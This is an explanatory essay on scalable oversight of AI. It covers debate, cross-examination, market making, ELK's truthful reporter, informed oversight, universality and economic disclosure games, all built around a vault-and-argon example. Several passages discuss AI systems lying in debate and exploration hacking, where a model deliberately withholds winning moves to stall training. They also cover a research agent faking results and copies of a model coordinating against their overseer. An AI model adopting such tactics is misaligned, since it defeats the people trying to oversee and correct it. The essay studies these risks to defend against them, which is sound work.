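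Their best example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She also has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that her two figures add up to the total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures must be wrong too. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice has to divide that half in the same way, and they repeat this until a single number remains. The judge then checks whether that number is prime. This takes about 20 steps, and the judge never examines the other 999,999 numbers. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no wrong figure to point to.

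Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and don't expect trainable AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The results show that, in theory, the limit would be the debaters' ability and the quality of their training, rather than the judge's limited time.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of optimal play. A critic that never thinks of the air is not playing optimally, so the theorem doesn't cover its debates. If the defender also ignores the air, the owner will accept the plan just as they would have without any helpers. Optimal play also means winning before this particular judge. In the theorem, the judge's program is correct by definition when it checks the last step. If a human judge reliably misunderstood the last answer, the wrong side would win, and better debaters would only exploit the error more consistently.

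Training also has to reach this standard and stay there. Irving and colleagues worry that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty because they no longer encounter it, and start losing to the next dishonest strategy that appears.

### Cross-examination

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, tried debate with human debaters arguing about physics puzzles that confused the judges. In free-form debates, the dishonest side could ignore awkward questions or pretend not to understand them, so the researchers made the rules stricter. Under the new rules, each debater supports its position with two to four short claims, and the other objects to particular ones. They pick one disputed objection, and the next round is only about that. The judge decides the whole debate on the last, narrowest dispute.

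A different problem appeared under these rules. With only 250 characters for an argument, even honest debaters make ambiguous statements, and a dishonest one can choose whichever meaning is convenient. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a pocket of air inside it is melting in a tub. A debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean only the ice, which does displace more water after the air has gone, or the ice and air together, whose displacement doesn't change. The debater could mean the ice when challenged on the displacement, and the ice and air together when challenged on the overflow.

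Their remedy is cross-examination. At any point, a debater may question a copy of its opponent taken just after an earlier statement. The copy has no access to what has happened since, so it can't adjust its answer to the coming attack. The questioner can ask several times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. If the opponent is consistent, the questioner learns which meaning to attack, and if not, the questioner can show the judge the contradiction.

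In the vault, the defender might argue that the room is sealed whenever it contains gas, so nobody can be hurt. "Sealed" could mean that the gas doesn't leak out, which is true but doesn't protect a guard who goes in. Or it could mean that nobody can enter, which would protect the guard but is false in a power cut. The critic asks an earlier copy of the defender which it meant. If it meant that the gas doesn't leak out, the critic can attack the conclusion that nobody can be hurt, and if it meant that nobody can enter, the critic can challenge that claim by questioning the reporter.

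In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long for a judge to read. The extra power comes from separating the witnesses. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about two systems that answer questions without being able to communicate. Neither knows what the other has been asked, so they would have to make a false story fully consistent in advance, which is much harder than improvising one.

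People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues also proposed teams of two. If a debater seems to have adjusted an answer to suit the argument, their partner, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, answers the same question. The challenger's partner then tries to tell the two answers apart, and if the partner can, the challenger's team wins the debate.

Their rules also tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, so the judge can accept any claim both debaters agree on. They argue that this is safe for rewarding honesty, since the assumption only has to make honesty beat each dishonest strategy, but they had not worked out its effects on machine learning. The assumption is risky when applied to silence. If neither debater mentions the air, the judge should not conclude that both have checked it. Cross-examination also did not solve the next problem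 they identified, in which a long argument contains a flaw but neither debater can say where.

### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) replaces the two debaters with a predictor and an adversary. The predictor estimates what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure. The adversary writes something to move the person's opinion as far as possible from that estimate, in either direction. The predictor then revises its estimate and the adversary tries again, until the estimates stop changing. Developers then keep only the predictor.

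Hubinger's analogy is a prediction market. Suppose people are trading on whether the owner will accept the argon plan, and the price implies a 90% chance of acceptance. A share that pays $1 if the owner rejects the plan would cost 10 cents. A trader who knows about the argon could buy these shares, then ask the question about breathing in front of the owner. If the implied chance of acceptance falls to 5%, each share is worth 95 cents. Anyone with an argument that the price doesn't reflect can profit this way, so a stable price suggests that no such arguments are left.

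The adversary has an incentive to raise things that the owner hasn't considered. It gets no reward for an argument that the predictor already expected, so it has less reason to repeat one alarming phrase about every plan. Because it has no assigned side, it can also be rewarded for reassuring the owner. If a harmless use of argon has frightened the owner, and the predictor expects the owner to stay frightened, the adversary's best move is to ask the question whose answer shows that the gas clears before anyone can enter.

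Hubinger thinks this could reach a better result than ordinary debate, because the final estimate should reflect every potentially convincing argument, not just the best ones for two positions. But a stable belief can still be wrong, and Hubinger acknowledges that people might find false arguments more convincing than true ones. He would let the adversary cross-examine its earlier versions, so that it could earn a reward by exposing a lie one of them told.

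The adversary must also care only about its reward for the current step, because one that planned ahead might release its information in tiny pieces to earn more rewards. Hubinger traces this problem to an earlier proposal by Katja Grace, which would reward a liar each time something it said changed the listener's mind. Christiano had concluded that the proposal was unworkable for this reason. Hubinger sees the requirement as an advantage, arguing that it should be easier to check that a system isn't planning beyond one step than to check that its plans stop at the end of a debate.

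A more serious objection, raised in the comments on Hubinger's post, is that the predictor at best learns what a person would think after reading some number of arguments. In a debate of the same length, the hope is that the winner gives the answer a person would reach after examining the whole tree of possible arguments, which is exponentially larger. Hubinger later changed the procedure to let the person question the predictor about other matters while thinking. This might help, since a short argument could then rely on conclusions the predictor had reached elsewhere. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) has since applied market making to groups of language models and presents it as a possible alternative to debate.

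### An honest debater with limited computing power

In the prime-counting game, the honest debater wins only if it knows the true counts, and the theorem allows it as much computation as it needs to find them. Real systems have limited computation, so a liar that would lose in theory might win if honesty requires examining every possibility while a lie requires only a plausible story.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed games that avoid this. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have little work to do. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to solve it and win the debate, or roughly 20 million steps for a million-step problem. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the problem is. This holds even against a dishonest debater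 with unlimited computing power.

In the basic version, one debater writes out every step of its reasoning. The other points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example is a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Nobody could afford to have lawyers read every draft a model produced during training, but a person could judge the few sentences the debaters dispute.

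They also extend the result to inconsistent judges. In the original game, the debaters could argue only about processes with a fixed outcome. The new version treats each human judgement as partly random, so the same person might answer the same question differently on two occasions. The honest side still has an advantage. The researchers checked the main theorem for this case using Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

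Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for using rivals. Several famous theorems show that a weak judge can check the work of a powerful but untrusted system without any rival. These theorems fail when the work depends on a source whose inner workings nobody can examine, such as human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recover efficient checking by making two systems compete. They allow the source to include other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings, so a truthful reporter would seem to fit the same role, provided the debaters could predict what it would say.

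The main limitation is that the debaters have to write out their reasoning in a form that a person could check, given enough time. For the vault, the planner would have to write a long argument that the plan is acceptable, with steps such as "the diamond stays on the pedestal" and "the lock holds during normal operation". The critic could then dispute any false step, and the reporter could settle the dispute. But if the agreed procedure for assessing plans doesn't include checking the air, every step could be correct and the plan could still kill the guard. The result means that a thorough assessment takes little work to verify, but someone still has to decide what the assessment should cover.

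### Why debate does not supply the reporter

Debaters can challenge each other's claims, so in the argon case the owner could possibly do without a truthful reporter. A critic could show the owner the line of the plan that opens the valve, along with a chemistry textbook, and the defender would struggle to answer. This works because the owner can follow every step. The hard cases are those in which the planner's knowledge can't easily be turned into such an argument.

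Christiano and colleagues consider using debate, or a similar method, to train the reporter. They assume it works as well as anyone could hope, producing honest assistants that teach people as much as they can about the vault. A person taught this way then operates the vault, sometimes tampering with it in ways an untrained person would miss, and records what really happened. Developers use these records to train the reporter.

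The difficulty is that the planner learnt instead by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a network to improve its predictions, whether or not anyone can understand the result. Teaching people the same things through arguments and experiments might take far more computing power. Christiano and colleagues draw a comparison with AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take much more computing power to train.

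If developers can't afford the difference, the planner will know things that even the best-informed people do not. A reporter that gives the answer a well-informed person would give will match every training record. The planner might then find that a harmless-looking pattern of memory use corrupts the camera's software, through a property of transistors that no person or assistant understands, and that reporter would say that the camera was working normally.

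Restricting the debaters to accurate evidence doesn't solve this either. Suppose the reporter may argue only by showing footage of the vault, rendered from any camera angle it chooses. If the planner finds a deception that leaves no trace in any footage the reporter can show, the reporter can't expose it. The owner is back to adding cameras and hoping the planner can't defeat them all.

*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate IDA*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the argument about gradient descent is entirely about cost. An owner who cares about the diamond could pay for a reporter that keeps up with the planner, or use debate to choose the vault's actions so that no opaque planner is involved. Diamond owners aren't racing each other. The post imagines an owner who told his friends they were wasting money by paying five times more for a debate-based vault,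 and who then lost his own diamond.

The reply is right about the vault but less convincing for competing companies or countries, where whoever accepts an opaque planner gets a more capable system for the same money. Christiano and colleagues care about cost because competitors are tempted to accept such a planner. Cost was also the only objection left, because they had deliberately set aside the others, including whether debate trains honest assistants at all.

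Christiano and colleagues do see a use for critics in building a reporter. Confident mistakes in the training labels favour a reporter that repeats those mistakes, so they would like an error rate as low as one in a billion. An AI critic could point out how each confident label might be wrong, and people could leave out the doubtful cases. They expect this to be fairly easy for a system that can predict both what will happen and what people will believe. They also think a sufficiently sophisticated critic might make people doubt anything, so they would want to train the critic with something like debate.

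## What the helpers must be trusted to do

An owner who takes questions from an assistant or a critic relies on that helper in several ways, but a truthful reporter makes some of this reliance unnecessary. The amount matters because almost anyone could supply a helper that required little trust.

### What the reporter can check

The owner does not have to trust the helpers to be honest about the plan, because the owner can check any claim about it with the reporter. The owner could even take questions from a helper they did not trust at all, much as a detective can follow up an anonymous tip.

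The reporter can't settle matters that the planner knows nothing about, such as the new sealant, and it can't confirm a helper's account of its own work. Suppose a critic tells the owner, "I've been through the whole plan and there is nothing else worth asking." The planner may know nothing about how the critic spent its time. The owner could attach a second truthful reporter to the critic and ask whether the critic had thought of any question it didn't raise. This would reveal questions the critic deliberately withheld, but not questions it never thought of.

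The reporter can't help find the questions. If the helper doesn't mention the air, the owner can't tell whether it checked the air and found it safe, never thought of it, or thought of it and kept quiet. So the owner needs some reason to believe that the helper would have mentioned a danger. Whether it would have depends on what it can learn about the plan, how widely it searches, and whether it overlooks the same things as everyone else involved.

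### Informed oversight

"Informed oversight" is Christiano's name for the problem of finding out everything an agent knows about how good its proposed action is. Being more intelligent than the agent isn't enough, as his original example of plagiarism shows. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a new painting and it copies an obscure old one. The system knows which painting it copied, but a much more intelligent overseer who saw only the result would have to search through every painting the system might have used.

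The wiki entry *informed oversight* considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its output, so that the overseer has all the agent's information. But the overseer would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind is organised, and the entry's author would prefer a solution that makes only weak assumptions about that organisation.

Christiano also raised the possibility of rewarding the agent for explaining itself. The agent would choose an action and an explanation together, and its reward would be the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation was. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose the planner gets 10 points for the argon plan if the owner likes it, none if the owner learns about the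 gas, and 4 for a full explanation. The planner does better by giving a bland explanation and getting the 10 points. Offering more than 10 points for a full explanation would fix this case, but it could also lead the planner to choose plans because there was a lot to explain about them.

A truthful reporter lets people learn what the planner knows without reading its internals or rewarding it for confessing, but someone still has to search for the plan's effects. A helper could go through a huge list of possible effects, asking the reporter whether the plan would change the air in each room, contaminate each nearby well, and so on. It wouldn't need to understand how the plan works, because it would only ask about outcomes. But it would miss any effect that wasn't on the list, and a helper that knew what the planner knows would have a much better idea of what to include.

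### Universality

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define what it would take for a helper to know everything that the system it examines knows. Roughly, a family of question-answering systems is universal if, for any computation, it includes a system better informed than that computation. He hoped that this system would need to be only slightly more powerful than the computation.

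He infers the helper's beliefs from its answers. The computation the helper examines may not answer questions, so he allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. For example, if a chess program plays as though it is trying to win, its moves may imply a belief that Black will win a particular line.

"Better informed" is hard to define, because even someone who learns a true fact will sometimes move further from the truth on another matter. Christiano therefore defines it from the viewpoint of an outside observer. Write E for the observer's expectations, E₁ for the helper's and E₂ for the planner's. The helper "dominates" the planner if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about what the two of them believe,

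E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

If the helper dominates the planner, the observer expects the helper's estimate to be right on average, whatever they learn about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose the observer hears that the planner puts the chance of a guard suffocating at 30% and the helper puts it at 1%. The observer then settles on 1%, confident that the helper has already allowed for whatever led the planner to 30%. If the observer moves to 20% instead, they must suspect that the planner knows something the helper doesn't.

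The definition depends on the observer. Christiano notes that a debate judged by someone else can't be universal from his viewpoint unless he believes the judge knows everything he knows. So an owner might consider a helper fully informed when a gas engineer would not.

No single helper could dominate every computation, so each planner needs its own. In the practical version, developers train the helper jointly with the planner. The helper can use the planner's internal activity and its weights, the numbers that store what a network has learnt. Christiano didn't think any of the practical designs he listed would be universal without further ideas.

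Christiano expected some kinds of reasoning to be much harder to match than others. If a planner makes predictions by simulating every atom in a room, its simulation may contain Alice and Bob, but nothing in it is labelled "Alice". The helper has to find a hypothesis that links patterns of atoms to people. Christiano hoped this wouldn't be much harder than finding the physics had been. He was more worried about methods that work for no reason anyone can state. He imagined a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a table of numbers under certain constraints and reading off one entry. If the forecasts are good, the other entries probably carry information too, but the helper has to work out what each row stands for and whether to believe it.

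With a truthful reporter, the helper doesn't have to do this translation, because the reporter turns the pattern of atoms into an answer about the guard. Universality would still help the owner, because X could be how satisfied they would be with the plan if they understood all its consequences. A universal helper's estimate of X would already account for the suffocating guard, so the owner wouldn't need to ask about air. But estimating this X is very close to answering the question about a plan's overall consequences that narrow elicitation excludes as too demanding. A universal helper would therefore probably be harder to build than the reporter whose gaps it was supposed to fill.

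### What explaining everything would cost

Such a helper might take too many resources to be practical, even if it is possible in principle. Christiano and colleagues argued that teaching people what the planner knows could take more resources than training the planner. They were discussing how to train the reporter, but the argument applies equally to helpers. They wanted a method that added only a little to what the planner itself required, and ideally a shrinking share as planners grew.

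They call the extra cost plausible but don't claim to have proved it. In a footnote, they allow that someone might show that groups of people doing science could learn anything gradient descent can, which would undermine the argument.

They also consider a more efficient approach, imitative generalisation, which searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them, with AI help, make the best predictions. People would get the benefit of gradient descent without having to make its discoveries themselves. But the picture that predicts best may leave out familiar things such as diamonds and robbers, or may keep the words and change their meaning. An owner who adopted such a picture might predict the vault's footage very accurately without knowing that there was a guard to ask about.

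Christiano and colleagues also make a more hopeful comparison. Suppose that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the program, along with a way to watch the results as a video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the program's rules from scratch. But with the program running and people visible in the video, we might need only a few years to find which parts of the program correspond to which parts of ordinary life. If so, understanding a finished planner could take far less work than rediscovering what it knows. They weren't satisfied with this argument, because they couldn't yet describe how people would recognise the right correspondence.

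The argument about resources is strongest against schemes in which the helper has to teach the overseer. A helper that only proposes questions can need far fewer resources, because it only has to suspect the right outcome, which the reporter can then confirm. It loses this advantage when nobody would suspect the outcome without understanding the plan.

### Questions that no helper tries

A helper could know all about the plan and still never mention the air, because training by reward strengthens only what the helper does. Suppose a critic has a one-in-a-million chance of asking about breathing in each debate, and it trains on 100,000 debates. There is about a 90% chance that it never asks, and so never learns that asking wins.

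This can happen by accident, but a capable system might also avoid a winning move on purpose, so that training doesn't reinforce it. This is called exploration hacking, and it is the main threat that Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, outline the safety case that a developer might one day make for a system trained by debate.

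Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and does what would take a person a week or two. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. To show that this is safe, the developers would have to defend four claims:

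1. Training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better by changing its behaviour.
2. At that point, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. The errors that remain can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Exploration hacking threatens the first claim. Developers would normally conclude that training had finished when the debaters stopped improving, but the debaters would also stop improving if one of them had never tried its best argument. Buhl and colleagues therefore required an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. They did not know how to get a robust guarantee and called this a major gap. They also called their focus on exploration hacking "mostly a hunch", since training could stall for other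 reasons.

One of their early ideas is to freeze one debater and train the other further against it. If the frozen debater still wins about as often, they would take that as evidence that it hadn't been holding back. In the vault example, developers could freeze the plan's defender and give the critic much more training. If the critic then found the question about breathing, they would know that the earlier training had stopped too soon. But a critic that was avoiding the question might keep avoiding it. Another idea is to draw many attempts from a model the developers already trust and keep the best one, which sets a minimum for what a debater should have found. If the trusted model brings up the air once in a thousand attempts, a critic that never does looks suspicious.

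Buhl and colleagues see an advantage in this approach because developers wouldn't have to define or detect scheming, which is hard to pin down. Developers would only have to show that the system wasn't giving up reward. As Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, this is much less useful if the reward is wrong. For example, if the judge dismisses the breathing question, even a critic that has explored every option will learn to stop asking it.

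Their argument also covers only low-stakes uses, where it takes many bad decisions to cause serious harm. The vault is a high-stakes use because a single approved plan can kill the guard.

### Helpers that miss the same things

Buhl and colleagues propose a stricter check for the finished research paper. The developers train a version of the model as a checker, hold several debates about the paper, and use the paper only if it passes every debate. Suppose a bad paper has a 20% chance of passing one debate. If the debates were independent, it would have only a 0.03% chance of passing five. But if it passes because the checker has never learnt to look for that sort of error, its chance of passing all five stays close to 20%.

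Using several different models should help if they make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether they do. They measured the similarity between two models by comparing how often the models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

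The correction matters because accurate models often agree just by being right. Take two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong answer about 1% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. A score of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

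In their first experiment, nine models judged the answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 hard questions, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more accurate models were more similar to the judges and also deserved higher scores. When the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from a larger Llama model. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the small model 41%.

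Goel and colleagues sorted 130 other models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. The finding that matters most for choosing critics is that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The cause is unclear. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain it. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and a different network architecture didn't seem to be enough to avoid it.

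This is only indirect evidence about helpers. The similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, the study didn't test debate, and the models are now well behind the strongest ones. Choosing the same wrong option is also different from failing to think of the same question. Still, it would be surprising if models that made the same mistakes had completely different blind spots, and even a moderate overlap would make a second critic much less useful. Suppose each of two critics overlooks the air 20% of the time. If their lapses are unrelated, both will overlook it 4% of the time, so the second critic catches 80% of the first one's lapses. If the lapses have a correlation of 0.5, both will overlook it 12% of the time, and the second critic catches only 40%.

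### A copy of the planner as critic

An owner could avoid the problem of access by using a copy of the planner as the critic. The copy would start with all the planner's knowledge, so the developers wouldn't have to train that knowledge into a separate critic. Irving and colleagues' self-play already trains debaters against copies of themselves. But the copy would also have the planner's blind spots.

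Some of these matter less than they seem to. If the planner doesn't know that the sealant is toxic, the copy won't either, but the reporter couldn't have confirmed the danger anyway. The main loss is that a critic with different knowledge might have suggested asking whether anyone had tested the sealant.

Blind spots about what is important are more serious. The planner's computation may represent that the vault has no oxygen without treating this as a risk worth mentioning. A copy of the planner would start with the same blind spot. Rewarding the copy for finding flaws would correct this only to the extent that it happened to try new questions, and it would rarely try a question that the planner would almost never ask.

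Copies might also find it easier to work together against the owner. Buhl and colleagues list this as a possible weakness in their argument. Separate runs of the same system might coordinate without exchanging messages, since each could expect the others to make the same choice.

A critic from another developer would have less in common with the planner, but in an ordinary debate it would have to work out the plan's effects from the outside. The truthful reporter reduces that disadvantage, because an outsider can question the planner as freely as a copy can. The owner would probably do best to use both, with the copy raising dangers that only the planner could suspect and the outsider raising those the planner would never think to mention. Judging by Goel and colleagues' results, an equally capable outsider may add less than the owner hopes, so it would be sensible to take some questions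 from sources other than language models, such as accident records or a gas engineer's checklist.

### Who checks the helper?

Whichever helpers the owner picks, someone has to judge whether they choose good questions. The owner is then again trying to evaluate a system that may know much more than they do. A second assistant could suggest ways to test the first, but someone would have to test the second too.

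The same difficulty affects Buhl and colleagues' check on research papers, because somebody had to choose the questions the debaters argue over, such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. Buhl and colleagues point out that a paper could pass with claims that were all true but subtly misleading.

The standard reply is inductive. People start with a helper simple enough to check, use it to help train a slightly stronger one, and repeat. Christiano and colleagues appeal briefly to this idea in a footnote, as protection against an AI system that could persuade people to doubt anything. *Towards formalizing universality* makes a similar argument. If a process f designs a new process g, people can trust g because they trust f and f trusts g. A helper that knows everything f knows will also know why f expects g to work.

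Applied to the choice of questions, the argument has three premises:

1. People can check that the first helper asks the questions that matter about simple plans.
2. If people and their current helper can together ask the questions that matter about plans of one level of difficulty, they can train a new helper that does so for slightly harder plans.
3. A chain of such steps reaches plans as difficult as the planner's, at a cost that developers will pay.

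It follows that the last helper in the chain asks the questions that matter about the planner's plans.

The first premise is fairly safe, because people can compare the helper's questions with those of experts and with records of what went wrong. The third depends on the cost argument, though a helper that only asks questions should be cheaper to train than one that has to explain everything. The second is the weakest, because trainers can see and correct a bad question, but they can correct the omission of a good one only if one of them thinks of it. Harder plans may bring dangers that nobody had reason to consider at the previous level, so omissions can pass unnoticed from one helper to the next. Small losses would also add up. If each new helper kept 99% of the good questions and added none, only about 60% would be left after 50 steps.

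A stronger helper would presumably add some questions of its own, and Goel and colleagues provide some evidence that student models can surpass their teachers. They used small models to label training data for larger ones, with 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Before training, the larger models averaged 75.1% accuracy and the small ones 79.2%. Training on the small models' labels raised the larger models to 82.5%, but they also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. On test questions that the small model got wrong but the larger model would have got right if trained on correct labels, the larger model was right only 72% of the time.

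The larger models gained more on tasks where they and their teachers had initially made different mistakes. If capable models make increasingly similar mistakes, each helper in a long chain may have less to learn from the one before. The tasks had known answers, so they don't measure whether a student learns to raise subjects that its teacher never mentioned.

Developers could test that more directly. They could take dangerous plans from accident records, keep those where the current helper and its human partners failed to ask about the danger, and see whether the next helper asked. If it did, that would be good evidence for the second premise, though only for kinds of danger that have already hurt someone.

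## Whether rivalry reveals what the overseer never considered

When a danger appears in no accident record, the owner depends on some helper having a reason to mention it. Economists study a similar problem in disclosure games, where an informed party tries to influence someone's decision by choosing which facts to prove. The party can be vague or silent, but it can't prove anything false.

Helpers who question a truthful reporter are in much the same position. A helper defending the argon plan can show the owner the reporter's answer about the diamond and leave out its answer about the air, but it can't get the reporter to say that the vault is safe to enter. The economists' results therefore apply fairly directly, with the helper as the informed party and the reporter's answers as the proof.

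### How silence gives a seller away

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that a single interested party can end up revealing everything, provided that the decision-maker knows which variables matter, knows what the party wants, and reasons carefully about both. In that case, competition between interested parties, which is conventionally thought to bring out all the facts, may be unnecessary.

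A game from Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, helps to explain why. A seller has one of four kinds of a good and knows which. Each unit sells for $4 and costs him nothing to make, so he wants to sell as many as possible whatever he has. He can prove exactly which kind it is, or prove something vaguer, such as that it is one of two kinds. The buyer's payoff depends on the kind and on how many units they buy:

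| Units bought | Kind 1 (worst) | Kind 2 | Kind 3 | Kind 4 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 20 |

A fully informed buyer would buy one unit of kind 1, two of kind 2, three of kind 3 and four of kind 4.

Suppose the four kinds are equally likely and no seller proves anything. The buyer's best choice is then to buy two units, for an average payoff of 11.75. A seller with kind 3 or 4 could sell more by proving his kind, so he does. The buyer then knows that a silent seller has kind 1 or 2, and buying one unit or two gives the same average payoff, 12. A seller with kind 2 might lose a sale by staying silent and loses nothing by proving his kind, so he proves it too. Only sellers with kind 1 stay silent, so the buyer infers kind 1 from silence and buys one unit.

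Economists call this unravelling. The buyer can skip the intermediate steps by assuming the worst that a seller's proof allows. If a seller proves only that he has "kind 2, 3 or 4", the buyer should treat it as kind 2, because a seller with anything better would have ruled kind 2 out. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, derive this scepticism from a general assumption that players are cautious and never completely dismiss a possibility still consistent with what they have seen and with the other side acting sensibly. The argument would fail if an optimistic buyer treated the same proof as evidence of kind 4.

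The result needs several things to be true:

- The seller knows what he has.
- He wants to sell more whatever he has, and the buyer knows this.
- He can prove exactly what he has if he chooses to.
- The buyer can list the possibilities and work out what silence means.

Suppose that, in the vault, only a defender of the plan questions the reporter, and the owner knows to check for breathable air. If the defender never brings up the air, the owner can infer that the answer would hurt the plan, and reject it. But the owner could also have asked the reporter about the air directly, so unravelling adds little when the reporter is truthful.

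Scepticism is more useful against careful wording. If the defender asks whether the door can open "while the system is running normally", a sceptical owner assumes it can open at other times, because otherwise the defender would have left out the qualification.

Real people aren't always this sceptical. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) reports that, in experiments with a single relevant attribute, informed parties often withhold bad news and the people they are trying to influence stay too optimistic about whatever is missing. *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games* (Li and Schipper, 2020) found more sophisticated play overall, consistent with fairly long chains of reasoning, but in theory longer chains are needed as the number of quality levels grows.

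### Misleading with true answers

When scepticism fails, a helper can mislead without saying anything false. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a salesman whose chart lists one furnace as having a lower lifetime cost, including fuel and purchase price. The chart may be accurate, but the customer didn't choose which furnaces or costs to include. *Strategic Argumentation* gives further examples, including a doctor who may profit from one treatment and whose patient doesn't know which factors to consider.

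The same evidence can be strong or worthless depending on who picked it. Suppose there are 20 questions worth asking about a plan, and three have alarming answers. If the plan's owner picked ten questions at random, they would have only about an 11% chance of missing all three, so ten reassuring answers would be fairly good evidence that the plan was safe. But a defender who has seen all 20 answers can always find ten reassuring ones, and the owner would know to ask about the other ten only if they knew how many questions there were.

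A critic, though, has every reason to show the owner one of the three alarming answers.

### Why a rival can replace suspicion

The game can also include a competitor who earns more when the buyer buys less. If a trusting buyer is about to order three units of a product that is kind 1, the competitor gains by proving its kind. If the buyer is about to order one unit of a product that is kind 4, the seller gains by proving its kind. Any mistake hurts one of the rivals, who can correct it. The buyer doesn't have to be suspicious, understand either side's motives, or interpret silence.

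Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties can reduce or even eliminate a decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare. Outside these cases, competition doesn't generally protect a naive or poorly informed decision-maker, and in some situations the decision-maker needs both competition and scepticism.

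An easier-to-apply summary of the requirement, from the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, is that in every possible state of the world, some informed party must want the state to be known. Vaccari (2023) describes a case that meets it, in which two equally well-informed parties have conflicting interests and would lose too much by misreporting to do it. The decision-maker can then make the right choice every time by relying on them. A truthful reporter already prevents misreporting, so the harder requirements for the vault are that the parties have conflicting interests and are informed.

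### A subject the buyer has never thought of

So far the buyer has known the possibilities and been unsure only which one was true. The vault's owner is worse off because they haven't thought of breathing. Economists call this unawareness, and it means the owner doesn't become suspicious when nobody mentions breathing.

Li and Schipper's four kinds of good differ in quality, which is low or high, and in whether they have an extra feature. The feature makes a low-quality good worse and a high-quality good better, so kind 1 is low quality with the feature, kind 2 is low quality without it, kind 3 is high quality without it, and kind 4 is high quality with it. In a second version of the game, the buyer is unaware that the feature exists and values every good as though it lacked the feature.

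A seller with kind 1 can now prove that the quality is low and stop there. The buyer thinks this must be kind 2 and buys two units, expecting a payoff of 16. The buyer gets 8 but would have gotten 14 by buying one unit, and the seller earns $8 instead of $4. The buyer can't reason that an honest seller would have mentioned the feature, because the buyer doesn't know it exists. A seller with kind 4 does mention the feature, because that raises his sales from three units to four, so the buyer hears about it only when it's good news.

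Heifetz and colleagues prove more generally that when a buyer is unaware of some dimension of quality, the seller may not fully reveal the quality, even if both sides reason as cautiously and carefully as in the ordinary case. Information still unravels along the dimensions the buyer knows about. In their example, as in Li and Schipper's, the buyer assumes a default for the missing dimension that is better than the truth. If the default were worse than the truth, the seller would tell the buyer about that dimension.

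People assume that rooms have air, which is dangerous for the owner of the vault. A defender who stays silent about the air benefits from that assumption. The owner learns all about fire, theft and the camera, and believes they have been thorough.

An owner who knows that people overlook things could be suspicious of every plan, but that wouldn't help to tell the argon plan from a safe one. Heifetz and colleagues quote a reviewer who thought that knowing we overlook things made caution more natural for players who may be unaware of part of the game. The sceptical buyer could assume the worst about four listed possibilities, but an owner who assumed the worst about everything a defender left out would reject every plan, because no defender can mention everything.

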